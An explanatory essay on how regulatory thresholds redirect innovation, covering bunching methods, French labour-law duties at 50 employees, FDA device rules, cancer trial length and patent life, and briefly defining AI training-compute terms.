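# How regulatory thresholds redirect innovation toward unregulated categories

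## What a regulatory threshold is and how it can change what gets built

A regulatory threshold is a line in a rule that decides which duties apply to a product or a firm. Legislators and regulators draw these lines by size, by an attribute of the product, by the technique used to make it or by its type. A French company takes on a block of labour-law duties when it reaches 50 employees. Many American states tax restaurant meals and exempt groceries, so their tax codes must define a restaurant meal. On the stricter side of a line, a company may face a tax, a reporting duty or premarket approval, which means a regulator must approve the product before anyone sells it. On the other side is an exempt category, a class of product that the rule leaves out or treats more leniently. Companies usually know where the line is and can plan their next product around it.

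Regulations draw lines between categories of products because nobody can write a separate rule for every product. Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation*, examine this problem in sales taxes. A tax authority cannot set a rate for each of an endless number of possible goods, so it sorts goods by traits that an inspector can observe. A good invented after the law passed can then be classified by its traits, without new legislation. But this system creates notches, points at which a tiny change in the product causes a jump in the tax its maker owes. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, use the word for any policy where a marginal change in behaviour leads to a discrete change in a tax or subsidy. Most of the theory concerns taxes, but Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod expect the same logic to apply to many regulatory provisions.

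### What the heavier category costs

Some of the cost is a fee. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists a fee of $636,732 for a full premarket approval application in the year from October 2026. The fee for a 510(k), a lighter filing in which a company claims that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, is $28,653. The ratio is about 22 to 1, including for small businesses, which pay a quarter of each fee. The fee is usually a minor part of the cost, since premarket approval also tends to require more testing.

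Delay also costs money, because revenue starts later on money already spent. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) finds that the pioneer in a new class of medical device spends 34 percent longer in regulatory approval than the companies that follow it, a difference of 7.2 months. Its back-of-the-envelope estimate is that a delay of that length costs at least 7 percent of what a company spends to bring a new high-risk device to patients. The study compares pioneers with followers, not heavily regulated categories with lightly regulated ones, so it shows only roughly what a seven-month delay costs. Approval times also had little to do with how novel the technology was, which is at least consistent with a third kind of cost, uncertainty, since a company may not know in advance what the regulator will want to see.

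A company in the heavier category may also face burdens it isn't billed for. It may have to disclose test results, designs or ingredients, some of which its rivals may later read, and it may have to reorganise itself. *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) describes the rules in France before 2018, when a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, spend a minimum share of its revenue on training, and form a plan with the labour ministry if it wanted to dismiss workers collectively.

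### The responses open to a developer

A company whose next product would land in the heavier category has roughly these options:

- It can stay below the line by limiting the size of the product or of the firm itself. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, describe a clear bulge of French firms just under 50 employees.
- It can change an attribute or a technique so that the product changes category, as American arrow makers did when they met an excise tax on shafts of 18 inches or more with shafts of 17.9 inches.
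- It can claim likeness to an approved product. Companies filed 4,151 510(k)s in fiscal 2025, by the count in FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, against 581 filings for premarket approval and its main kinds of supplement.
- It can launch elsewhere first, as Johnson & Johnson did with its drug-coated Cypher heart stent, on sale in Europe about a year before the FDA approved it in 2003.
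- It can abandon the project. French firms just below 50 employees respond to a rise in export demand with much less new invention than other firms do.
- It can comply, which Johnson & Johnson also did, since the Cypher stent went through full premarket approval in the United States.

As the stent shows, a company can take more than one of these routes with the same product.

### A worked example

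The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that each firm makes one product, and that a product of size x earns 100 − (x − s)², where s is the size at which it would earn the most. A firm that builds at size s earns 100. It earns 1 less if it misses s by one unit, 4 less if it misses by two, and 9 less if it misses by three. A government then sets a threshold at 10, and every product larger than 10 brings a compliance cost of 9.

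A firm with s of 10 or less builds what it would have built anyway. A firm with s = 12 can build at 12 and comply, which leaves 100 − 9 = 91, or build at exactly 10, which leaves 100 − (10 − 12)² = 96, so it builds at 10. A firm with s = 14 would earn 84 at 10 and 91 by complying, so it complies and builds at 14. The break-even firm has s = 13, since (13 − 10)² = 9. Every firm with s between 10 and 13 therefore builds at 10, and nobody builds anything between 10 and 13. Economists call this pattern, an unusual number of products on the cheaper side of a threshold and a gap on the other side, bunching, and they can use it to estimate how strongly firms respond to the threshold.

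For a compliance cost of C, the firms that stop at the line are those with s between 10 and 10 + √C:

| Compliance cost | Firms that stop at 10 | Firms that comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s from 10 to 11 | s above 11 |
| 4 | s from 10 to 12 | s above 12 |
| 9 | s from 10 to 13 | s above 13 |
| 16 | s from 10 to 14 | s above 14 |
| 25 | s from 10 to 15 | s above 15 |

The range widens more and more slowly as the cost rises, and quadrupling the cost only doubles the range. In the top row, a cost of 1 is one percent of the firm's profit, yet it is enough to make a firm shrink its product from nearly 11 to 10. This happens because a firm loses very little by straying slightly from its ideal design, so even a small saving can justify a noticeable change. Above a cost of 100, every firm would lose money by complying. Firms with s below 20 still profit by stopping at 10, and firms with s above 20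 build nothing.

Gillitzer and colleagues find the same division among buyers: some never wanted more than the threshold allows, some settle for a product at the threshold, and some want the taxed trait enough to pay the tax. Unlike the products in the toy example, theirs have two traits, and a buyer who settles for less of the taxed trait takes more of the other. The product at the threshold can therefore differ from the one it replaced in ways the rule doesn't cover.

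### Redirection, reduction and relabelling

At a compliance cost of 9, the invented rule changes some products but eliminates none. This is redirection, a change in what kind of thing people develop. Reduction, a fall in how much they develop, begins only when the cost passes 100 and some firms give up.

A regulatory threshold can both reduce innovation and change its mix. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the French duties act like a tax of about 2.6 percent on profit and lower aggregate innovation by around 5.7 percent, enough to reduce annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. These figures depend on the model they fitted to data on French firms. The loss appears only among incremental patents. Radical patents do not decline, whether identified by later citations or by the novelty of their text. The economists' explanation is that a firm about to cross the threshold would rather cross it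 by a wide margin. The remaining patents also lean toward labour-saving automation.

Some kinds of regulation do hinder radical innovation. The French study reports that Griffith and Macartney (2014) compared subsidiaries of multinational firms across countries with stronger and weaker job protection, and found that radical innovation suffered where protection was stronger, while incremental innovation did not.

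A rise or fall in innovation in one category doesn't show whether total innovation changed or effort moved between categories. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases in which the FDA lightened its rules for some established types of medical device but not others. The quantity and quality of new technologies rose in the types with lighter rules, most of all among smaller firms and firms with less regulatory experience. Either new effort or engineers moving over from device types still under the old rules would produce that result. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what companies would have developed without the change.

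A company can also cross a threshold by relabelling a product without changing it. Ontario's sales tax exempts basic foods but covers biscuits and wafers if their makers package and market them as rivals to chocolate bars, so a new wrapper might make a wafer exempt. Other companies change the product itself. According to R&D World's report on Sallee and Slemrod's research, American carmakers changed vehicle weights, tyres and aerodynamics to get past fuel-economy thresholds. Many cases fall between these two. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back. Gillitzer and his co-authors call this tax-driven product innovation, where the maker repackages traits that engineers could already combine. Their model leaves out inventions that make new combinations possible,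 so findings about repackaging may not apply to research.

### Directed technical change

Well before economists studied notches, Hicks proposed in 1932 that when something like labour grows expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. The modern version of this theory, called directed technical change, holds that costs and prices affect the kind of research people do as well as the amount. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, separated two forces. The price effect draws inventors toward scarce inputs, because goods that depend on them sell for more. The market-size effect draws inventors toward abundant inputs, because more people can use the invention. Which force is stronger depends on how easily one input can replace the other. In the model of clean and dirty energy that Hémous and Olsen (2021) present in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*,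 the expected profit from a clean invention relative to a dirty one depends on relative prices, the relative size of the two markets and how advanced each technology already is. A carbon tax lowers the price that dirty producers receive, which makes clean inventions relatively more profitable. When clean and dirty energy are good substitutes, the more advanced technology attracts further research, so the effects of an early push in either direction can last.

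Some of the best evidence comes from the car industry. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, sorted car patents from 80 countries into clean ones (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) and dirty ones (internal combustion). Firms that faced higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Hémous and Olsen give the elasticities as close to 1 and −0.5, so a 10 percent rise in the fuel price goes with about 10 percent more clean patents and 5 percent fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to keep inventing in the category they had patented in before. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, cites an older study of air conditioners and water heaters in Sears catalogues from 1957 to 1993. Higher energy prices made the models more efficient without a significant effect on the overall amount of technical change,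 so the direction of innovation may respond more than the amount. These results show only that developers respond to the general kind of pressure a threshold creates, because a fuel price changes gradually while a threshold adds a lump of cost to one category.

### When redirection does harm

Whether redirection is a problem depends on what people build on the less regulated side of the threshold. Governments sometimes want redirection. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that has restricted ozone-destroying CFCs since 1989, gave chemists a reason to look for replacements. Dugoua (2020), reviewed by Hémous and Olsen, found that patents on CFC substitutes rose by 4000 percent relative to similar molecules. The 17.9-inch arrow is close to harmless, since it is only a tenth of an inch shorter and reduced the Treasury's revenue somewhat.

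Redirection does harm when the exempt category contains products with the same dangers and fewer checks, or when a developer gives up a better design to stay exempt. More generally, Acemoglu's 2023 paper finds that the market, left alone, sends too much research toward technologies whose damage falls on other people and toward those that sell at a higher markup over cost. Lightly regulated products have a wider margin than their heavily regulated rivals, so by the same reasoning they will attract research whether or not the public benefits, though this extends his model and is not one of its results. Some redirection may still be worth accepting. Gillitzer and his co-authors show that when a government has only a few tax rates to work with, notches are generally part of the best system available, even though people rearrange their products around them.

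### Terms for AI models

Legislators have begun to set thresholds for artificial intelligence too, some based on the computation used to train a model and others on a company's revenue or the type of model. An AI model is a large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a computer adjusts until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this adjustment takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It can serve as x in the worked example, since a developer chooses it and a legislator can set a threshold on it. Unlike the length of an arrow, it measures what went into the product, not what the product can do.

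Post-training is further training after the first large run. A developer may fine-tune the model on a smaller set of selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains similar abilities with less compute of its own. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone may download and run. They can also post-train it on their own machines, and the original developer cannot recall the copy.

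## How researchers measure whether a rule changed the direction of innovation

When a regulation discourages a company from developing a product, there is usually no record of the product, because nobody patents it, tests it or submits it to a regulator. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, faced this problem with cancer drugs. In the data, a drug that companies pass over because it would take too long to test looks the same as one that nobody wanted or that scientists didn't yet know how to make. Every method of measuring redirection therefore needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what companies would have developed without the rule, and the methods differ mainly in where they get it. Economists have used products far from the threshold, categories whose rules stayed the same, categories exempt from the burden, and research that public agencies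 pay for.

### Counting products around a threshold

The most direct method is to look for bunching. Suppose again that a rule adds a compliance cost to every product larger than size 10. An economist counts the products in each size bin, then fits a smooth curve through the bins away from the threshold. She uses the curve to estimate how many products the bins near the threshold would have held without the rule.

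| Size of product | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 9 to 10 | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| 10 to 11 | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| 11 to 12 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The excess mass is the number of extra products divided by the number expected in the bin, here 30/40 = 0.75. Each bin is one unit wide, so the 30 extra products would fill three quarters of a bin, and the firms that made them would otherwise have built at sizes between 10 and 10.75. If a firm loses the square of the distance it moves from its ideal size, as in the earlier example, the firm at 10.75 lost 0.75², or about 0.56. That firm was only just willing to move, so the compliance cost must be about the same, and the economist can estimate it without seeing any firm's accounts.

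In this example, the 30 extra products below the threshold match the 30 missing above it. If 45 were missing and only 30 were extra, firms might have abandoned the other 15 or moved them into a category the histogram doesn't cover.

The estimate assumes that the curve has the right shape, that the rule affects only products near the threshold, and that nothing else draws firms to size 10. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. Customers may already prefer size 10 because it is a round number, for example, or another law may favour it. Economists first used the method on incomes and later on other things, including car weights in Japan. It needs many products to fill the bins, so it is a weak test for very large AI models, of which there are few.

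Regression discontinuity, a common method, compares products just below a threshold with products just above it as though chance had put them there. According to *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024), its assumptions no longer hold when people can choose their side of the threshold, which is why economists use bunching instead.

### What a cluster can't show

The number of products that bunch depends on how far firms will move to avoid the rule and on how many firms would have built just above the threshold without it. The example took the second number, 40 firms per unit of size, from the fitted curve. If the true number were 60, the 30 extra products would come from a stretch half a unit long, and the implied compliance cost would be 0.25. If it were 15, the stretch would be two units long and the implied cost would be 4, which is sixteen times as high.

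Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, turned this into a general critique. They studied income tax, where economists use bunching to estimate an elasticity, the percentage by which people's taxable income changes when they keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar. They proved that, without assumptions about what people would otherwise have earned, a cluster at a tax threshold is consistent with any elasticity above zero, so it shows that people respond but not how strongly. A clean gap above the threshold could help, because its far edge shows how far people moved. But even then the researcher must assume a particular form for people's preferences, and real data rarely contain clean gaps.

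They also showed how much the assumptions matter, using 1960s tax returns of married American couples. The table gives estimates of the elasticity at the income where the tax rate rose from 0 to about 16 percent. One method draws a straight line across the excluded range, and the other extends a flexible curve (a polynomial) from the data outside it. The bounds assume only that the hidden part of the distribution stays between its values at the two edges.

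| Range excluded on each side | Straight line | Polynomial | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| $2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 | 0.385 |
| $3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.908 |
| $4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 | 1.516 |

In the top row, the polynomial estimate is above the upper bound because the two calculations measure the edges differently. Researchers choose the excluded range largely by eye, and here that choice moves the straight-line estimate from 0.088 to 0.390. Defenders of the method reply that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, but Blomquist and colleagues call this circular because the length of the stretch depends on the elasticity being estimated.

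To work within these limits, *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) develops estimators that show how the answer changes with the assumptions. In data on an American tax credit, the estimates held up under different assumptions for unmarried self-employed people but not for married ones. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) proposes reporting a range instead of a single number. It also notes that researchers can often compare the data with another year or jurisdiction where the threshold doesn't exist, which seems the most useful suggestion for studying innovation. If products cluster at size 10 only where and when the rule applies, the rule very probably caused the cluster, even if its cost to firms remains uncertain.

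### French firms near 50 employees

A cluster of firms below a threshold doesn't show whether those firms invent less or invent different things. Aghion and colleagues studied this question in France, where a set of labour-law duties begins at 50 employees. They matched tax records from 1994 to 2007 to patents by the owner's name. The sample has 182,347 firms that had between 10 and 100 employees when they first appeared in the data, and only 4,084 of them filed a patent in those years.

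The share of firms with a patent rises almost in a straight line with size, drops suddenly just below 50 employees, and then rises again more slowly. The economists explain the drop with a model in which firms grow by inventing new product lines and the duties act as a tax on profit. A firm that crosses the threshold pays this tax on all its product lines, not only the newest. In the fitted model, a firm at the threshold has about 14 lines, so a 2.6 percent tax on all of them removes about 37 percent of the gain from adding one. A firm already above the threshold loses only 2.6 percent of the gain.

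Firms with 48 employees might differ from other firms for reasons unrelated to the law, so the economists ran a second test. They measured changes in foreign demand, which a small French firm can hardly influence, for the products each firm already exported. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a 10 percent larger market led to about 1.1 percent more patents on average. The response was much weaker among firms with 45 to 49 employees, just below the threshold, even when the economists allowed every firm its own trend in patenting. This is stronger evidence than the drop itself, because it compares how firms reacted to an outside event.

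The estimate of the tax comes from firms away from the threshold. The line relating patents to firm size is flatter above 50 employees, with a slope 0.949 times the slope below 45. In the model, this ratio equals (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)), where τ is the tax and η describes how fast the cost of research rises as a firm does more of it. With η = 1.5, a value from earlier research, the exponent is 2, and (1 − τ)² = 0.949 gives τ = 0.026.

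Their estimate that the duties cut aggregate innovation by 5.7 percent (5.4 percent in an earlier version) is calculated from this tax, and it is much less certain than the drop near 50 employees. Other ways of measuring the slopes give taxes between 1 and 5 percent. When the economists simulated the statistical uncertainty in the slopes, a quarter of the losses were about 1 percent or less and a quarter were 10.5 percent or more. Raising η from 1.3 to 2 lowers the loss from 9.2 percent to 2.9 percent. Among exporting manufacturers, who invent more, the loss is about 15 percent, and the export test gives 14.4 percent. The study supports the conclusion that the duties reduced invention, but the size of the reduction remains uncertain.

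The line might instead flatten above 50 employees because larger firms do a different kind of research. The economists checked British and American firms, which have no such jump in duties at 50 employees, and found no similar flattening. Social security records show less bunching at 49 employees than tax records do, so some of the bunching could come from firms under-reporting their staff. This matters less for the estimate of the tax, which leaves out firms with 45 to 49 employees.

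The economists found that the loss falls on incremental patents, which is a change in the direction of innovation. They counted a patent as radical if it was among the 10 percent most cited in its field and year. When export demand rose, firms with 45 to 49 employees had almost no shortfall in radical patents compared with other firms (an estimate of −0.2, with a standard error of 0.8), but a large shortfall in the remaining 90 percent (−6.3, with a standard error of 2.5). It is reassuring that their other measure, the novelty of the patent's text, agrees, because its correlation with citations is only 0.1. But highly cited patents are rare, and a modest fall among them could be too small to detect in this sample. When the economists added radical innovation to their model, the aggregate loss fell only slightly, to 5.3 percent.

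### Comparing categories before and after a rule changes

When regulators move a whole category of product across a threshold, economists can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in that category with the change in a category whose rules stayed the same. Suppose that inventors file 20 patents a year on each of two types of medical device. The regulator moves the first type into a less strictly regulated class, and a few years later inventors file 50 patents a year on the first type and 30 on the second. The economist assumes that filings on the first type would also have grown by 10 if its rules had stayed the same, and attributes the other 20 to the rule change.

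The method assumes that the two types would have followed parallel trends without the change. Researchers check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years. If they were, the assumption is more plausible but not proven. The main risk is that the regulator chose the category because innovation in it was about to increase anyway. In his work on medical devices, Rogers excluded reclassifications that manufacturers had petitioned for, because patenting in those device types jumped in the year of the announcement. Companies may also expect a change and delay filings until it happens, which lowers filings before the change and raises them afterward.

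The comparison also fails if inventors move over from the category whose rules stayed the same. Suppose that both types of device would have reached 40 patents without the change, and that inventors moved ten patents' worth of work from the second type to the first. The numbers are again 50 and 30, and the estimate is 20. The total is 80 with or without the change, so the rule added no innovation. It moved ten patents, which the estimate counts twice, as a gain in the first type and a loss in the second. Economists can look for this by checking whether the second type fell behind a third category that is too remote for inventors to move from. Rogers found no spillovers onto similar device types, and suggests this is because many device inventors are physicians who work within one specialty.

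### Comparing with research that escapes the burden

Economists can study a rule that hasn't changed if it burdens some projects more than others and exempts a few categories. They check whether research is scarcer where the burden is heavier, and whether the same pattern appears among the exempt categories. If research is scarce in the heavily burdened categories only because the science is hard or the market is small, it should be just as scarce in comparable exempt ones. Budish and colleagues made this comparison for cancer research. Their exempt group was cancers for which companies may use surrogate endpoints, measures that stand in for survival and so shorten trials.

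The exempt and regulated groups may not be comparable. Regulators might grant an exemption because scientists already understand a disease well enough to trust a quicker measure. In that case, the exempt category would attract more research even without the exemption. Researchers can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by comparing how research varies within each group instead of comparing the groups' totals.

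Even a convincing comparison of this kind shows only that the burden affects research, not that the effect is harmful, since anyone would rather have a useful drug in three years than in eighteen. Budish and colleagues therefore also compared private research with publicly funded research. A public agency also has reason to prefer quicker projects, but it doesn't need to recover its money from sales before a patent runs out. If private research falls off more steeply than public research as projects get longer, the difference is a sign that companies are avoiding long projects that would be worth doing.

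This comparison assumes that public agencies choose roughly what society would want and face the same scientific opportunities as companies, which may not be true. An agency that sees companies avoiding long projects may fund those projects for that reason. Public research would then lean further toward long projects than it would if companies funded their share, and the comparison would exaggerate how far companies fall short. Agencies also follow political priorities, which could bias the result in either direction. Budish and colleagues use the two tests together because the exempt cancers address the concern about scientific opportunity and the public trials address the question of harm.

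### Measuring direction

All of these methods also need a way to sort innovations by type, and patents are the most common source of data for this. Patent offices assign each patent to a technology class, so researchers can count the patents in each class and use citations from later patents to measure their influence. Researchers can get more detail from the text. Aghion and colleagues used a set of 64 numbers, computed by Google, that summarises each patent's text, and measured novelty as the distance between a patent's numbers and those of earlier patents in its field. They also trained a program on patents that other researchers had already classified as automation or other types, and used it to classify the rest.

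Patents miss inventions that a company keeps secret or can't patent, and the French study treats them as a much noisier measure outside manufacturing. Citations take years to accumulate. A company may also respond to a rule by patenting less while inventing just as much, so a drop in patents doesn't necessarily mean a drop in invention. A patent also doesn't show whether a product would have fallen above or below a threshold, unless the threshold is based on something described by the patent's text or class.

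Trial registries record work closer to the finished product. The cancer registry that Budish and colleagues used lists which patients may enrol in each trial, so a researcher can link every trial to a type and stage of cancer. But registries cover only projects that reached testing in patients, so they miss ideas that a company dropped in the laboratory, possibly because of the rule. A simple count of trials also gives a study of 30 patients the same weight as a study of 3,000.

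Submissions to a regulator are closer still, because they record products that a company intends to sell. But makers of the lowest-risk medical devices in the United States generally need only to register their facilities, so most of these devices never appear in the FDA's records of submissions. If the FDA moves a type of device into that class, submissions for it nearly stop, even if companies are designing more of them. Rogers therefore also uses patents, which inventors can file for devices in any class.

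## Trial length and the shift of cancer research toward late-stage disease

The FDA normally approves a cancer drug only after trials show that it extends patients' lives or delays the return of the disease. The same standard takes much longer to meet for some cancers than for others. Many patients with advanced cancer die within a year or two, so a trial can soon show whether a drug delays death. Patients with early cancer often live for decades, so researchers must wait much longer for enough deaths or relapses to compare treatments. Although the FDA has no separate rule for early-stage drugs, its standard makes them more expensive to develop, much as a regulatory threshold would.

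Budish and colleagues illustrate this with two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One enrolled men whose cancer had spread, about 20 percent of whom survive five years. The researchers followed patients for a median of 12.8 months, found that the drug added 3.9 months of life, and finished the trial in 3 years. The other enrolled men whose cancer was still confined to the prostate, about 80 percent of whom survive five years. The median follow-up was 9.1 years, and the trial took 18 years. The company Cougar Biotechnology paid for the 3-year trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, paid for the 18-year one.

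### How a long trial uses up a patent

A US patent lasts 20 years from filing. Drug companies almost always file before they test a drug in people, because a rival might file first or a disclosure might make the drug unpatentable. Each year of testing therefore shortens the period of protected sales by a year. If a company filed on the first day of each prostate trial, it would have 17 years of patent left after the 3-year trial and 2 years after the 18-year trial. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 gives qualifying companies back half a year for each year in trials, up to five years, as long as the extension doesn't bring the remaining patent life above 14 years. The drug with the 18-year trial would then have 7 years left, less than half as many as the other.

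A long trial distorts research because it reduces the company's reward faster than it reduces the drug's value to society. Patients go on benefiting after the patent expires and cheap generic copies appear, but the company earns little from those years. Budish and colleagues calculate the share of a drug's useful life during which the company earns monopoly profits. For a drug that reaches the market t years after its invention, with a patent of T years, the share is

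(1 − δ)/(1 − ηδ) × (η^t − η^T · δ^(T − t))

δ is the weight of a benefit next year relative to the same benefit today, allowing for the risk that a better drug comes along. The factor η measures short-termism. It equals 1 when a company is as patient as society, and less when managers or investors discount the future too heavily. The table uses the illustrative values T = 20 and δ = 0.95 and ignores the Hatch-Waxman extension.

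| Years from invention to sale | Company's share, η = 1 | Company's share, η = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 36% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 18 | 10% | 4% |

Patent expiry alone gives even a perfectly patient company much less reason to develop the 18-year drug, and impatience weakens the incentive further. An impatient company would still favour the 3-year drug if patents never expired, so either cause could produce the same pattern of research.

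### Fewer trials where patients live longer

To see what researchers chose to study, Budish and colleagues took cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 in a National Cancer Institute registry and matched them to survival records for each type and stage of cancer. Their counts by stage are below. A trial open to patients at several stages is counted once for each stage.

| Stage | Patients alive after five years | Trials |
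|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (returned after treatment) | not measured, generally few | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (spread to distant organs) | about 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (spread nearby) | about 50% | 10,404 |
| Localized | about 70% | 6,083 |
| In situ (not yet invasive) | not measured, generally most | 152 |
| Prevention | does not apply | 523 |

Budish and colleagues write that there were fewer than 500 prevention trials, but their chart shows 523. Even with the higher figure, there were about 34 recurrent-cancer trials for every prevention trial.

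They then compared 201 groups of patients, most of them defined by one type of cancer at one stage. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials, or about 11 percent fewer after adjusting for the number of patients. The pattern was similar across stages of the same cancer. It also held when they excluded metastatic cancers, so heavy research on patients near death doesn't fully explain it.

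### Blood cancers as the exempt group

Budish and colleagues used leukemias and lymphomas as their exempt group to check whether scientific difficulty or weak demand explains the pattern. The FDA has long accepted surrogate endpoints for these cancers, such as blood cell counts, which doctors can measure much sooner than survival. A trial in a slow-moving leukemia therefore needn't take much longer than one in a fast-moving leukemia.

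Drugs for other cancers also often relied on surrogate endpoints, though less often than drugs for blood cancers. Among 39 drug approvals between 1990 and 2002 for which the economists could find details, 92 percent of those for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53 percent of those for other cancers.

Among the deadliest diseases, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. This is expected if trial length matters, because trials in very sick patients are short anyway, and it counts against the idea that blood cancers are simply easier to study. At higher survival rates, trials were scarcer for other cancers and more common for blood cancers. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate widened the gap by about 300 trials, roughly 30 percent of the average for a group. Overall, blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same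 survival rate, or 59 to 78 percent more after adjusting for market size.

The comparison could still mislead if slow-moving blood cancers, but not fast-moving ones, were unusually promising for scientific reasons. With that caveat, Budish and colleagues estimate that cutting one year from the time between inventing a drug and selling it raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

### Private and public money

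Companies and public agencies both ran fewer trials where patients lived longer, but the decline was steeper for companies. For each 10-point rise in the survival rate, publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent and private trials by about 13 percent, so the private decline was about half again as large. Budish and colleagues describe the private effect as about 35 percent larger, which is the 4.4-point difference divided by the private decline.

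The economists know the funder for only about half of the trials, and they suspect that the unidentified funders are more often private. The missing data would distort the comparison only if it were related to survival rates, which the economists don't expect.

The contrast is sharpest among trials that lasted more than 20 years, longer than a patent. Public bodies funded essentially all of the roughly 120 such trials with a known funder, apart from six private trials whose recorded dates look like typing errors.

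Cancer prevention also fits this pattern. By 2011 the FDA had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer, and none had been developed with both private money and a full-length trial. Four relied on surrogate endpoints, including the cervical cancer vaccines, which companies tested for whether they prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease. The other two relied mainly on public funding. One was tamoxifen, already sold as a cancer treatment when a publicly funded trial showed that it could prevent breast cancer in high-risk women.

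### The estimate of 890,000 lost life-years

Budish and colleagues also estimated how many years of life patients lost because of the missing research. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the deadlier and the milder blood cancers. For other cancers, it improved mostly among the deadlier ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs* (2015). The economists used the blood cancers as a counterfactual to estimate how much other patients' survival would have improved if their trials had been as short as those for blood cancers.

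The gap averaged 13.2 percentage points of five-year survival. In the paper's data, going from certain death within five years to certain survival adds 8.1 years of life, so the gap comes to 8.1 × 0.132, or about 1.07 years per patient. Repeating the calculation for each type and stage of cancer and multiplying by the number of Americans diagnosed in 2003 gives a total of about 890,000 life-years. At $100,000 per life-year, a common value in health economics, that is $89 billion for patients diagnosed in a single year.

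The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from $7 billion to $172 billion, and it reflects only statistical error. It does not account for uncertainty about whether other cancers would have followed the same path as blood cancers. Earlier diagnosis through better screening can also raise measured survival without helping anyone. This probably makes the estimate too low, since screening expanded mostly for breast, prostate and other cancers outside the blood.

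The 890,000 years include the gain from extra research that even a perfectly patient public agency would do if trials were shorter, so the estimate doesn't measure how far companies fall short of what society would want. The study also can't separate the shortfall caused by companies' impatience from the shortfall caused by fixed patent terms. Longer patents would reduce only the shortfall caused by patent terms.

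The FDA's standard is only one source of the delay. Laboratory work takes time, early cancer progresses slowly, and doctors and insurers would presumably want evidence of longer life even if the FDA didn't require it. The study is good evidence that burdens that grow with time move research toward quicker projects, but weaker evidence about how much research would return if the FDA changed its rules.

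### When a surrogate misleads

Budish and colleagues conclude that finding more surrogate endpoints could be very valuable, but their theoretical case assumes an ideal surrogate, one that perfectly tracks what happens to patients. Blood counts in leukemia seem to come close, and the improvement in survival supports that. Many other measures may not track outcomes as well. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, tends to rise as prostate cancer spreads but doesn't drive the cancer, so a drug could lower a man's PSA without extending his life.

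Since 1992 the FDA has been able to give accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a further trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the benefit doesn't appear. Avastin, which adds about two months of life in advanced lung cancer, received accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no gain in survival, and in 2011 the FDA revoked the breast cancer approval. By then, women had been taking the drug, which has serious side effects, for more than three years.

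A poor surrogate can also redirect research. If a company can win approval for drugs that shrink tumours, it has reason to look for them whether or not patients live longer. Budish and colleagues accept that an invalid surrogate could increase research without improving survival. Surrogates also do little for early-stage research if regulators accept them mainly for late-stage disease. Of the 39 approvals in the sample, 25 were for late-stage cancer, only 4 were for early-stage cancer, and the rest didn't specify a stage. Slightly shortening trials that are already short won't bring many companies into prevention.

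### Price clocks for pills and biologics

Another solution is to start a company's period of protection when the drug is approved, so that a long trial doesn't shorten the time the company can sell the drug under protection. The United States already does this for biologics, which are large-molecule drugs made in living cells. A 2010 law gives them 12 years of exclusivity from approval, running alongside any patents.

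The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 also measures time from approval, but it limits profits instead of protecting them. It lets Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, negotiate prices for certain high-cost drugs. A negotiated price can take effect nine years after approval for a small-molecule drug, usually a pill, and after 13 years for a biologic, according to Charles River Associates' *Impact of Medicare Price Negotiation Program on Clinical Trials*. Drug companies and their supporters call the four-year difference the "pill penalty".

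Generic copies typically arrive 13 to 14 years after a brand-name drug's launch, according to a Senate submission from IPPI (2026), a patent-policy centre at the University of Akron that defends the current patent system. If a pill's negotiated Medicare price takes effect at year nine, its maker therefore loses four or five years of selling to Medicare patients at a price it chose. If the negotiated price took effect at year 13 instead, it would arrive at about the time generics were driving prices down anyway.

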